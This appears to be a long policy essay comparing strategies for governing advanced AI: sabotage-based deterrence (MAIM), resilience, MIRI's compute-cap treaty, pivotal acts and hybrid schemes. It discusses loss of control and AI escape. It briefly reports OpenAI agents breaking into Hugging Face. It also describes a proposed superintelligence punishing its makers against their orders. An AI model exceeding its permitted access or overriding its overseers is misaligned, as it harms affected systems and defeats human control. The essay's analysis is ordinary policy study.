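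Whether MAIM reduces the danger therefore depends on what governments already think. Leaders who are convinced that superintelligence is near and decisive are likely to consider sabotage anyway, so agreed steps and inspections would be an improvement. But if leaders are not convinced, persuading them could create the danger that MAIM is meant to manage.

### Riding out an attack

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller, strategists at RAND, proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy that would keep deterrence but drop sabotage. The name recalls an idea from nuclear planning. If a force can ride out a first strike and still retaliate, its commanders do not have to launch on a warning that may be false.

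Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to prevent wars that AI might cause without disrupting American progress in AI. The United States would do this partly by making its AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little. It would also develop ways to counter any new military capabilities AI gave its adversaries. Frelinger and Mueller want the strategy to work whichever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

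In the earlier calculation, resilience lowers the chance that a rival's sabotage succeeds. If that chance falls from 80 to 20 percent, the rival should accept only a 0.6 percent risk of war instead of 2.6 percent. Better countermeasures give the United States less to fear from leaving the Chinese project alone. If they cut the damage from a Chinese breakthrough from 100 to 25, the United States should also accept only a 0.6 percent risk of war.

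Resilience has limits as a deterrent. Mueller points out that a strong defence discourages attackers only if attacking has a downside for them. Missile strikes are expensive, but some attacks on AI targets need very few resources, so a rival might keep trying even with a tiny chance of success, though the attempts would do less harm. Defence is also expensive, and defenders have to pay in advance and cover every weak point, since an attacker can pick whichever one remains. Companies that want to move fast may refuse to pay unless someone convinces them of the danger.

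Rideout leaves more of the dangers on MAIM's list unaddressed than its defensive tone suggests. Frelinger and Mueller say that it is not a strategy for winning the race or for slowing it down. A rival could therefore begin an intelligence recursion without provoking any attempt to stop it, and Rideout does nothing to deter loss of control through recursion. It would counter superweapons only once they appear, whereas MAIM would stop the project that might design them. Responding that late is enough if new weapons take years to build, but it would be much less useful against an advantage that appeared in weeks.

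### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium and describes the promise as a mirror image of MAIM.

The promise would come with public assurances, openness about American policy, and restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries would not expect the United States to use them for conquest. Mazarr doesn't expect promises alone to overcome the distrust. He would add better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, continued investment so that the United States does not fall decisively behind, and a large resilience programme. This programme would protect AI facilities from a first strike and prepare the rest of society through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice at working with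 damaged systems.

He chooses these measures because he expects a long series of separate harms rather than one sudden shift in power. These harms include terrorists trying to make a pathogen, criminals attacking infrastructure, and AI systems causing damage that nobody intended. The July attack on Hugging Face is an example of the last. Bombing a Chinese datacenter would do nothing about most of these harms, but a country that could restore its power grid quickly would be safer no matter who had attacked it.

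Resilient Equilibrium therefore covers some problems MAIM leaves to nonproliferation and competitiveness. It includes cooperation with China against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Practice at working without damaged systems might also slow the growth of people's dependence on AI, although Mazarr does not present it that way.

Mazarr's approach gives up the power to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. If China began a dangerous recursion, the United States would have promised not to interfere, and could only improve its own defences and try to keep up. Mazarr accepts this because he does not believe that one leap could give either country permanent dominance. He relies on early detection and on research into keeping AI aligned and controllable to deal with loss of control. Resilience is a sensible answer to an AI that causes a blackout, because society can recover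 from one. It would be little help against the permanent loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because there might be nobody left who could recover.

The promise could also break down under pressure. Mueller likens China, if it faced decisive defeat in the AI race, to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought peace would be worse. He advises continuing rewards for restraint only as long as the restraint lasts, so that both sides keep a reason to honour the bargain. A promise not to attack gives China little to lose by cheating, unless it comes with something like shared research or trade in technology. But China may need less persuading than MAIM's advocates think. Mueller suggests it might be content to follow close behind the Americans and copy their work, in which case sabotaging American projects would make no sense.

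Mazarr's insistence on keeping up creates another difficulty, because if neither country will accept falling decisively behind, each must move as fast as the other and will see the other's effort as a reason for its own. His strategy might make the race less likely to end in war without slowing it down.

Governments could combine some parts of these strategies but not others. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attackers and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. If the United States hardened its AI industry as RAND's strategists advise, it would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on. Better ways to trace attacks would be useful under any of these strategies and would threaten only those planning an attack.

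## How do treaties and pivotal acts differ in what they would prevent?

MAIM leaves each government to judge when a rival's AI project has become intolerable. Under the strictest treaty proposals, governments would agree on a limit beforehand and keep to it themselves. MAIM's advocates want to keep one state from getting superintelligence before the others, while these treaties would keep everybody from getting it, even great powers that trusted each other. Advocates of a pivotal act want one group to build a powerful AI and use it to stop everyone else.

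### What MIRI's draft treaty would ban

The most detailed draft treaty comes from MIRI, where some of MAIM's most thorough critics work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its co-author David Abecassis also reviewed the methods of sabotage in *Refining MAIM*.

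The proposal defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so superhuman at thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the limits are on the computing used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does, and training a large model takes an enormous number of them. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

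DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

MAIM requires a government to work out what its rival intends. The draft treaty mostly avoids this because it treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt at superintelligence. A company that exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP to make a better chatbot would still be in breach.

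To make the ceiling enforceable, the draft would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone could use a legal private cluster to break the ban, but only very slowly.

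A larger hidden cluster would be much faster. At the same speed per chip, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and 1,000 would take 12 days. Scher and colleagues think governments can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. So a determined state could probably do some illegal training undetected. But one run just over the limit would not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, and a run 100 times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

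### Why the draft also limits research

That margin would shrink every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling anybody. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

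The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on methods for spreading training over scattered computers. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as finding drugs or modelling the climate. An international office would decide which restricted research to forbid and which to permit under monitoring.

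Monitoring researchers is the most intrusive part of the plan. Officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think the numbers are manageable, since the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI, and that this would be harder to detect than a large project.

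The draft's assumption that it was fairly safe to let companies keep using existing models has also become harder to defend. In August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. A year later, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. If governments signed the agreement now, companies would still have AI systems capable of doing research, and inspectors would have to find out what those systems were working on. Scher and colleagues say this is much harder to check than whether anyone is training a new model, and warn that it might become impossible if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement took effect.

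### Which dangers a halt would cover

If the halt held, it would prevent the superweapons and the runaway recursion that MAIM is supposed to deter. It would also prevent a slower, more careful advance toward superintelligence by several states together, which might not alarm any of them enough to provoke sabotage. A halt would remove part of the danger of a domestic takeover, too. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, and a halt would prevent this by keeping one from being built.

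A halt would protect less against terrorists. It would stop models from becoming better at designing pathogens, but Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall open-weight models people have already downloaded. A group could also retrain one of these models for a narrow purpose with far less than 10²² FLOP, an amount the agreement would permit without oversight.

The treaty would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that a government could misuse the power to monitor researchers and centralise chips. They think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny. That is plausible if superintelligence is close, but much less so if it is decades away, because the monitoring would start immediately in either case.

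### A treaty that names capabilities

Treaties of this kind are often based on computing limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium based on such a limit. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan that the campaigner Andrea Miotti helped write, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years. It would also ban three kinds of AI that might lead to it: AI that substantially improves other AI, AI that could reliably escape its operators' control, and "unbounded" agents, which choose open-ended goals for themselves.

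Such a list targets the dangers more directly. A ban on systems that can escape control might have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though they crossed none of MAIM's red lines. The ban on AIs that improve other AIs resembles Hendrycks's red line at recursion but would apply much earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI would arguably have broken it in 2026.

The list is about as hard to verify as MAIM's red lines, because someone would have to decide when an improvement is "substantial" or prove that a system could escape. MIRI's limits are much easier to check because they rely on counting operations, but they are cruder and would forbid many harmless models.

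### A treaty backed by airstrikes

Treaties can rest on force as much as MAIM does. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

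The threat is much like the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, but it is made for a different reason. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a project largely because a rival would gain from it. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, so he would consider a friendly country's datacenter as dangerous as an enemy's. He would also have members announce a limit that applied to themselves, which makes the strike easier to predict and avoid. A country that had refused to join would still hardly accept the members' right to bomb it, and if it had nuclear weapons, the strike could start a nuclear war, as any other attack on its territory could.

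### Is a moratorium toothless?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks et al., dismisses a voluntary moratorium. It points out that armed forces want many of the capabilities meant to trigger a pause, such as hacking. It argues that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. It also argues that without a threat of force, states would break the treaty.

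A treaty without inspections may not prevent a country from secretly developing what it bans. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after some of its scientists defected.

Scher and colleagues seem to agree with most of this, since their proposed agreement includes both inspection and force. Inspectors would monitor declared datacenters continuously, and a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the coalition's request, up to 20 times a year. Employees who reported violations would get protection and, if needed, asylum. Such measures might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner. A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over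 or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more.

As a last resort, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from hacking a project to destroying its chips by military force. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Treaties usually leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues state theirs openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement. They also recommend gathering chips in a few places, partly because the chips would then be easier to disable.

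Unlike a voluntary pause, this draft has enforcement measures, but they would work least well against the two countries that matter most. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the coalition, and the council could act only if both agreed. If American spies suspected a hidden datacenter in China, China could veto a surprise inspection and any finding that it had broken the rules.

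The United States could still act alone, because a member with credible evidence may take Protective Actions before the council has reviewed them. The United States and China would then be in roughly the situation MAIM describes, with one government deciding whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival based on evidence the rival disputes. But the American government would be better informed than under MAIM, because it would have a register of China's declared chips and inspectors in China's known datacenters, and China's refusal to open a site would be some evidence of cheating.

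The harder objection to a treaty is that nobody is about to sign one. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to do so, and they suggest starting with modest transparency measures and adding restrictions as concern grows. MAIM, at least in its minimal form, has an advantage here because a state can threaten sabotage without anyone else's consent.

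### The pivotal act

MIRI turned towards policy only in mid-2023. Yudkowsky's much bleaker *AGI Ruin*, published the year before, argued that if all the powerful groups held back, they would only postpone the disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. It reasoned that GPUs are everywhere, that knowledge of how to use them keeps improving, and that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

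Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that the first group with a powerful AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. An AI is unaligned if its builders have failed to make its goals compatible with human survival. In 2022, he treated a worldwide stop to AGI development as the only alternative to a pivotal act. MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit chips and research, is an attempt at such a stop.

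Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the GPUs in the world, perhaps with swarms of microscopic machines designed by an AGI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would have to be. He argues that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An AI that can stop every other laboratory is inherently dangerous, so its builders must have aligned it, at least well enough for this one task.

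*Pivotal act*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas (Arbital), defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Candidates include making some people far more intelligent, or copying fifty researchers' minds into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can do centuries of alignment work in weeks. All of the possible acts respond to the same danger, that someone builds a superintelligence that ruins the future. Terrorism and economic upheaval are relevant only if they lead to that outcome.

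The standard for a pivotal act is demanding. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace, which represents a superintelligence, turns up. Slowing the dealer by one percent doesn't count as pivotal. Even a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technology is only a borderline case. MAIM would count only if states used the time it gained to change the situation fundamentally, for example by agreeing on a verifiable treaty.

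### Why a rival would want to stop it

A pivotal act is almost exactly the kind of project that MAIM is supposed to deter. Suppose an American company had an AGI that could burn every GPU in the world. Some of those GPUs belong to the Chinese armed forces, so the AGI would have to get past Chinese defences, and a system that could do that might well be able to disable missile launchers. The company could promise to destroy only GPUs, but the Chinese government could not check the promise, and MAIM's argument starts from the claim that rivals cannot rely on such promises.

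The fear of losing control also applies to pivotal acts. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry one out with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects nearly everyone to die otherwise. A government that did not share this expectation would see a foreign group about to risk its citizens' lives, at odds far worse than the three in a million that Compton thought acceptable for the first atomic test.

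Rivals would also have an easier task than the group they wanted to stop, because they need only delay it until somebody else catches up. The group needs a powerful AGI, confidence that it is safe, and enough time to act before anyone else has one. A group that knew this would have strong reasons to work in secret and skip tests, which would make the AGI it depends on less likely to be aligned. The United States and China could avoid the conflict by carrying out a pivotal act together, but if they could agree on that, they could probably agree on a treaty.

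Even a successful pivotal act would create problems. *We should think about the pivotal act again* objects that people could make new GPUs after the old ones were burned, so the real plan would have to include suppressing humanity indefinitely. An advocate can reply that the machines that burned the GPUs could stay behind and prevent anyone from connecting new ones into large systems, which would keep AI development suspended. But whoever controlled those machines would be policing every country on Earth, probably without having asked any of them. A pivotal act therefore removes one danger by creating something very close to the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

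### Critch's objection and a reply

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody must prevent it. But in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore shut down the others by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities long before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate everybody. Critch says that people who argue for a pivotal act overlook this because they assume the company has to do everything itself.

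Critch also thinks the intention does harm before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they may come to distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race harder. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them.

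He opposes AI companies planning to destroy AI hardware themselves, but he doesn't object to sabotage in general. He wants humanity to develop ways of destroying the hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices, and one of his examples is an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. His position is therefore compatible with a version of MAIM in which governments have the means of sabotage.

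*AGI Ruin* suggests in reply that regulators would have to stop every dangerous project in the world, and keep stopping them as the technology got cheaper. Convincing some officials to regulate the leading companies would achieve much less than that. Events since 2022 partly support each side. Companies have shown governments many alarming capabilities, and governments have responded. The United States got Fable 5 switched off within hours, and it has begun talks with China about AI accidents. But neither country has agreed to limit the training of new models. Yudkowsky has since asked governments for a ban, which is closer to Critch's route than to a pivotal act.

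A unilateral act may still require political work. One commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* argued that a group that destroyed the world's GPUs would have to persuade or replace governments to keep society from collapsing. This does not look obviously easier than persuading them in the first place. Another commenter said that a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A pivotal act relies almost entirely on technical ability, and a treaty on political ability. MAIM requires fairly little of either, at least at the start, which is much of its appeal.

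### Sabotage beside an agreed halt

| | MAIM | MIRI's draft treaty | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | A bid for sole dominance, above all by recursion | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads towards superintelligence | Anyone else building a catastrophic AI |
| Who is bound | Rival great powers | All members, and in practice everyone else | Everyone except the group that acts |
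| Who enforces it | Each rival for itself | The coalition, or a single member as a last resort | The acting group, through its AI |
| Trigger | A rival's judgement that a bid is under way | A breach of the limits, or credible evidence that one is imminent | One group's possession of a powerful enough AI |
| Assumption about alignment | None, since rivals object whether or not the builder keeps control | Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence | One group can align a powerful AI well enough for one task |

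The last row shows why people who agree about the danger can support incompatible plans. A pivotal act is suicidal if nobody can align a powerful AI, but if one group can, a worldwide halt gives up a solution. MAIM does not depend on whether anyone can align such an AI, but the governments that would operate it might still need an answer before deciding how much risk of war to accept.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares sabotage with three other regimes and rates the danger in each. Under Light-Touch, companies keep developing AI with little regulation. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development everywhere. The paper's preferred regime begins with an "Off Switch", the legal and technical ability to stop AI development, and ends with a halt when governments decide to use it. Lock-in is the danger that the world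 gets stuck in a harmful condition, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are MIRI's judgements, and MIRI favours a halt. The halt's low ratings also assume that governments have agreed to it, which is the hardest part, and a halt that China had joined reluctantly might carry much more risk of war. The table is still useful because it separates loss of control from war. Sabotage scores better than a national project on loss of control because it slows AI down, but no better on war.

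The low rating for misuse under sabotage seems to rest on an assumption about security rather than on any effect of sabotage itself. Threats against great powers don't restrain terrorists, but MIRI expects a stable standoff to need projects that are secure enough to keep terrorists out and open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. The rating would be too optimistic if developers kept publishing capable open-weight models.

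The US National Project is the closest of the four to a pivotal act, because one country would use its AI to control everyone else's AI. It gets the worst ratings for war and lock-in, though a group that stopped after one limited act might deserve a better lock-in rating.

An Off Switch is easier to support than a halt because governments that disagree about whether to stop AI development could still want to be able to stop it. Much of the work of building one, such as finding chips and monitoring datacenters, would also make MAIM more stable, so the two regimes could share their early steps. But MAIM needs projects to remain vulnerable to a rival's sabotage, whereas governments with a working Off Switch could let companies guard their models as well as they liked.

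### Two hybrids

One recent proposal extends MAIM from two superpowers to many states. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Both the organisation and every member state could monitor the work and halt it if it went beyond agreed limits, which they would adjust as the technology changed. They could halt it by means ranging from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, one state intervening alone. Giving the states this power is meant to keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical.

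The proposal addresses a danger that neither MAIM nor a simple cap on capabilities removes. Two countries with equally good AI could still compete to use it more aggressively, automating their factories, armies and governments as fast as possible, until elected officials and citizens had little control left. An organisation that controlled most computing power could limit how states used AI as well as what they built.

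But if every member can halt development, each added member raises the chance that someone will do so by mistake or as blackmail. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance a year of doing this. The chance that at least one does is then about 4 percent a year with two members and 18 percent with ten. That would be tolerable if a halt only idled datacenters for a few days, but much less so if it meant an airstrike. The organisation would also need at least as much agreement as MIRI's treaty, since states would have to put their best computers under common control. Its supporters hope that countries such as France and Britain could start it as a small coalition and announce in advance what would provoke them to intervene. This would put pressure on the countries that stayed out, some of which have far larger armed forces.

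In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes an addition that would need no inspectors or weapons. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who broke an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The superintelligence they built would carry out the punishment. If it shared ordinary human values, it would understand that its makers had cheated, and might penalise them or refuse to reward them. Because the declaration would be public long before the system existed, developers would find it hard to keep out of the training data.

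Whereas MAIM works mostly by denial, this is deterrence by punishment, and it could be strong if racers believed in it. In the earlier example, racing offered a 90 percent chance of a prize worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 200, for an average of 70. Suppose that a superintelligence that honoured the declaration would turn the prize into a loss of 100, and that r is the chance that it would do so. Racing is then worth

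0.9 × (100 − 200 × r) − 20 = 70 − 180 × r

which is negative when r is above about 39 percent. Sabotage had to succeed more than 87.5 percent of the time to deter the same racer.

A government that broke a treaty to get superintelligence would choose how to train it, and would try to make it obey that government and disregard others' views on treaties. Manheim answers that an AI that disregarded past commitments and widely accepted norms would be untrustworthy, so building one would be self-defeating. That might worry a cautious developer, but a government confident of its control would probably see obedience as the goal. He claims only that the declaration would shift incentives at the margin, and making it would take very little effort. However, the declaration is hard to reconcile with his aim of reducing the risk of losing control, since a superintelligence that punished its makers against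 their orders would already be out of their control.

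## What does deterrence leave permitted, and how is the standoff meant to end?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets numerical limits, so a developer can work out what remains legal. MAIM sets no such limits. A state can do anything that doesn't alarm another great power enough to provoke sabotage, which leaves a great deal permitted. Hendrycks and colleagues want some of these activities to happen, address some in other parts of their strategy, and propose nothing for others.

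### What a rival would tolerate

Hendrycks and Khoja deliberately accept steady improvement in AI. Their plan has states compete over chips and industry, and they aim the threat of sabotage mainly at recursive AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a harsher standoff, in which fear of sabotage keeps every country's AI at a low level.

The difference matters to anyone who worries about very capable AI no matter who builds it. Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away at the pace of early 2025. A recursion running ten times as fast would reach it in one year. Supervised research at twice that early 2025 pace, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic, would take five years. A threat that stopped every recursion and nothing else would therefore delay superintelligence by four years.

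Armed forces could also go on putting AI into weapons and command systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend doing this, with some care, under the heading of competitiveness. Critics fear that it could undermine nuclear deterrence long before anyone has a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* imagines swarms of small drones that do serious damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim feels it has to answer with force. Autonomous weapons might also knock out a nuclear command system before its operators could react, and faster decisions, whichever model is used, leave leaders less time to call each other on a hotline. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues found that language models had worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models armed forces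 would use now.

A threat to sabotage frontier projects does little about military AI, because these systems can be quite modest and run in thousands of places. Trump and Xi's understanding on human control of military AI addresses the problem more directly, if anyone can check that both countries follow it.

Mass automation also falls under competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to make countries richer and would use taxes to support the workers it displaces. In a comment posted with Center for AI Safety's *From Leviathan to Guardian*, a reader objects that countries without such taxes will outcompete those with them, so MAIM will have to back the support for workers too. Tax competition is a real problem. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies because each feared that the others would undercut it, and the United States disowned the deal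 in 2025. But nobody would believe a threat to disable a datacenter over a tax rate, or over the gradual dependence on AI that automation brings.

The clearest gap is domestic surveillance, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn about without assigning a response. A foreign government loses nothing when a rival watches its own citizens more closely. MAIM might even make the rival's regime more secure. By Delaney's definition, an American superintelligence would disempower China if it led to the removal of the Communist Party or ended China's status as a great power. Successful deterrence protects the Party against both. That protection is a large part of why Beijing might accept MAIM, but it is a drawback for anyone who fears permanent tyranny.

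Finally, great powers could advance AI together, or each could tolerate what the other was doing. Delaney sees this as the whole point of MAIM as a policy. He describes the United States and China slowly and safely raising their capabilities side by side, with the threat of sabotage still in place. This outcome depends on progress being both slow and safe, and the threat of sabotage guarantees neither.

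### Two states at equal speed

By MAIM's standards, the situation would be nearly ideal if the two countries improved their AI at exactly the same speed, each could see everything the other was doing, and people still directed the research in both. Neither country could expect to dominate the other, and there would be no recursion to stop or hidden project to misread.

This could still end badly if the systems' capability exceeds the highest level that developers know how to handle safely. *Against racing to AGI* borrows this comparison from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the first the capability frontier and the second the safety range. In the table, both countries' systems start at 100 on an invented scale and gain 10 points a year, while the safety range starts at 130 and gains 5.

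| Year | American systems | Chinese systems | Safety range | Either country's lead | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 145 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 190 | 190 | 175 | 0 | −15 |

After six years, both countries reach and then pass the limit of what they can control, without either ever gaining on the other. If AI progressed by 5 points a year instead of 10, the margin would stay at 30. Slower progress would probably help even more than that, because safety researchers study each generation of AI while it is the newest, and halving the pace would give them twice as long with each one.

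In practice, nobody can measure where the safety range lies, so two governments could pass it without noticing. They might also notice and carry on, because a country that paused alone for a year would fall 10 points behind, the kind of gap that governments learn to fear under MAIM.

A serious objection to MAIM is that deterrence, as its advocates describe it, mostly regulates the gap between states, while the danger of losing control comes from the AI systems themselves. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, wrote that whether a rival's AI gravely threatens a state depends on the gap in capabilities, not their absolute level. That is right about the threat of domination, but two states can remove that threat completely and still face the danger of losing control of their systems.

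The best reply, from the same defender, is that states also have a motive for sabotage when they see a high risk that a rival will lose control of its project. An uncontrolled American system would threaten China even if China had an equally good one, so China would have grounds to intervene in year six without being behind.

The reply works well when one government is much more careless than the other, but less well when both are equally careless. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance a year of losing control of its AI, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them loses control is 19 percent. If China disabled the American systems, the danger would fall to 10 percent, but China would be ahead, and Washington would have good reason to see the attack as a bid for dominance. China could show that it meant well by halting its own work first, but it would then be simpler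 to propose that both countries stop, and in this scenario each could see whether the other had stopped.

Full visibility is therefore worth having even if nobody uses sabotage. The scenario lacks alarm, and leaders who aren't worried will neither restrain their own developers nor enforce restraint on others. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that leaders worried enough to do the first would probably be worried enough to do the second.

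### An end in a shared superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to be permanent, and they sketch a way out in their paper's conclusion. As AI spreads through the economy, countries get richer, their leaders see more to gain from trading with each other, and the great powers reach a détente. States could then build a superintelligence together through an intelligence recursion, carried out slowly and under the supervision of several governments. They would accept very little risk and would negotiate how to share the benefits.

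The red line forbids any one state from pursuing recursion quickly and alone. The standoff would end with the great powers pursuing recursion jointly, after having threatened to attack each other over it.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope to replace MAIM with a less ambitious, verifiable arrangement, which would still be deterrence but with better inspection. The two accounts are compatible if inspection comes first and the joint project later. Neither account gives a date or explains who would decide that the conditions had been met.

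Détente is the condition a government can do least to guarantee. The great powers of 1914 traded heavily with one another but still went to war, and decades of trade between the United States and China have not stopped their rivalry from worsening. The American–Soviet détente of the 1970s produced agreements, including the limits on missile defence, but ended within about a decade. A recursion that several governments supervised at a deliberately slow pace might well take longer than that détente lasted.

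The joint project would also give its members a reason to defect. If human review held the project to a tenth of the speed it could reach, and five years of work remained, a member that copied the models, took them home and dropped the review could finish in six months. Each member would have the staff and software for a breakout, and would know that the others did too. Delaney thinks that whether a MAIM regime can last for years or decades depends crucially on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rivals' compliance comes under pressure to defect first. States would therefore still need the threat of sabotage once the joint project began, perhaps more than at any other time.

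Hendrycks and colleagues would like states to keep the risk near Compton's three in a million, but nobody can promise that without knowing how to align a superintelligence. According to Delaney, if MAIM succeeds, its value is the chance that researchers solve alignment in the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States and China share. If that chance is close to zero, so is the value of MAIM, even if the standoff stays peaceful.

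*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to expect the time gained by a standoff to be useful. Laws, institutions and political agreements can't adjust as fast as software, and several of the worst risks need a political response at least as much as a technical one. But the paper also reports a worry that a long standoff could make AI systems harder to align. Each state would want systems that could police a powerful rival and push back by any means short of escalation, and training for that could reward AIs that seek power. Presumably, though, states would train AI to favour their own interests even without a standoff. The paper leaves open whether the net effect is good or bad, which seems fair, since nobody has any evidence on the size of either effect.

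### How long the threat would hold

The plan for a shared ending assumes that sabotage keeps working until the conditions are right. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this is unlikely. Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, and wrecking a datacenter doesn't destroy those. While the largest projects are stopped, building them keeps getting cheaper, and developers keep learning how to train models on scattered computers. Eventually someone can pass the old frontier without a large datacenter, so deterrence would delay AI progress but not stop it permanently.

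A rough calculation suggests that a saboteur might have difficulty finding the target after four or five years. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and that this number falls to a third of its previous level each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. The system would need about 1,200 chips after four years, which is roughly where they become unsure that governments could find a cluster, and about 140 after six. The difficulty would come sooner if chips improved, and later if states that no longer dared to run large experiments also made slower progress on algorithms.

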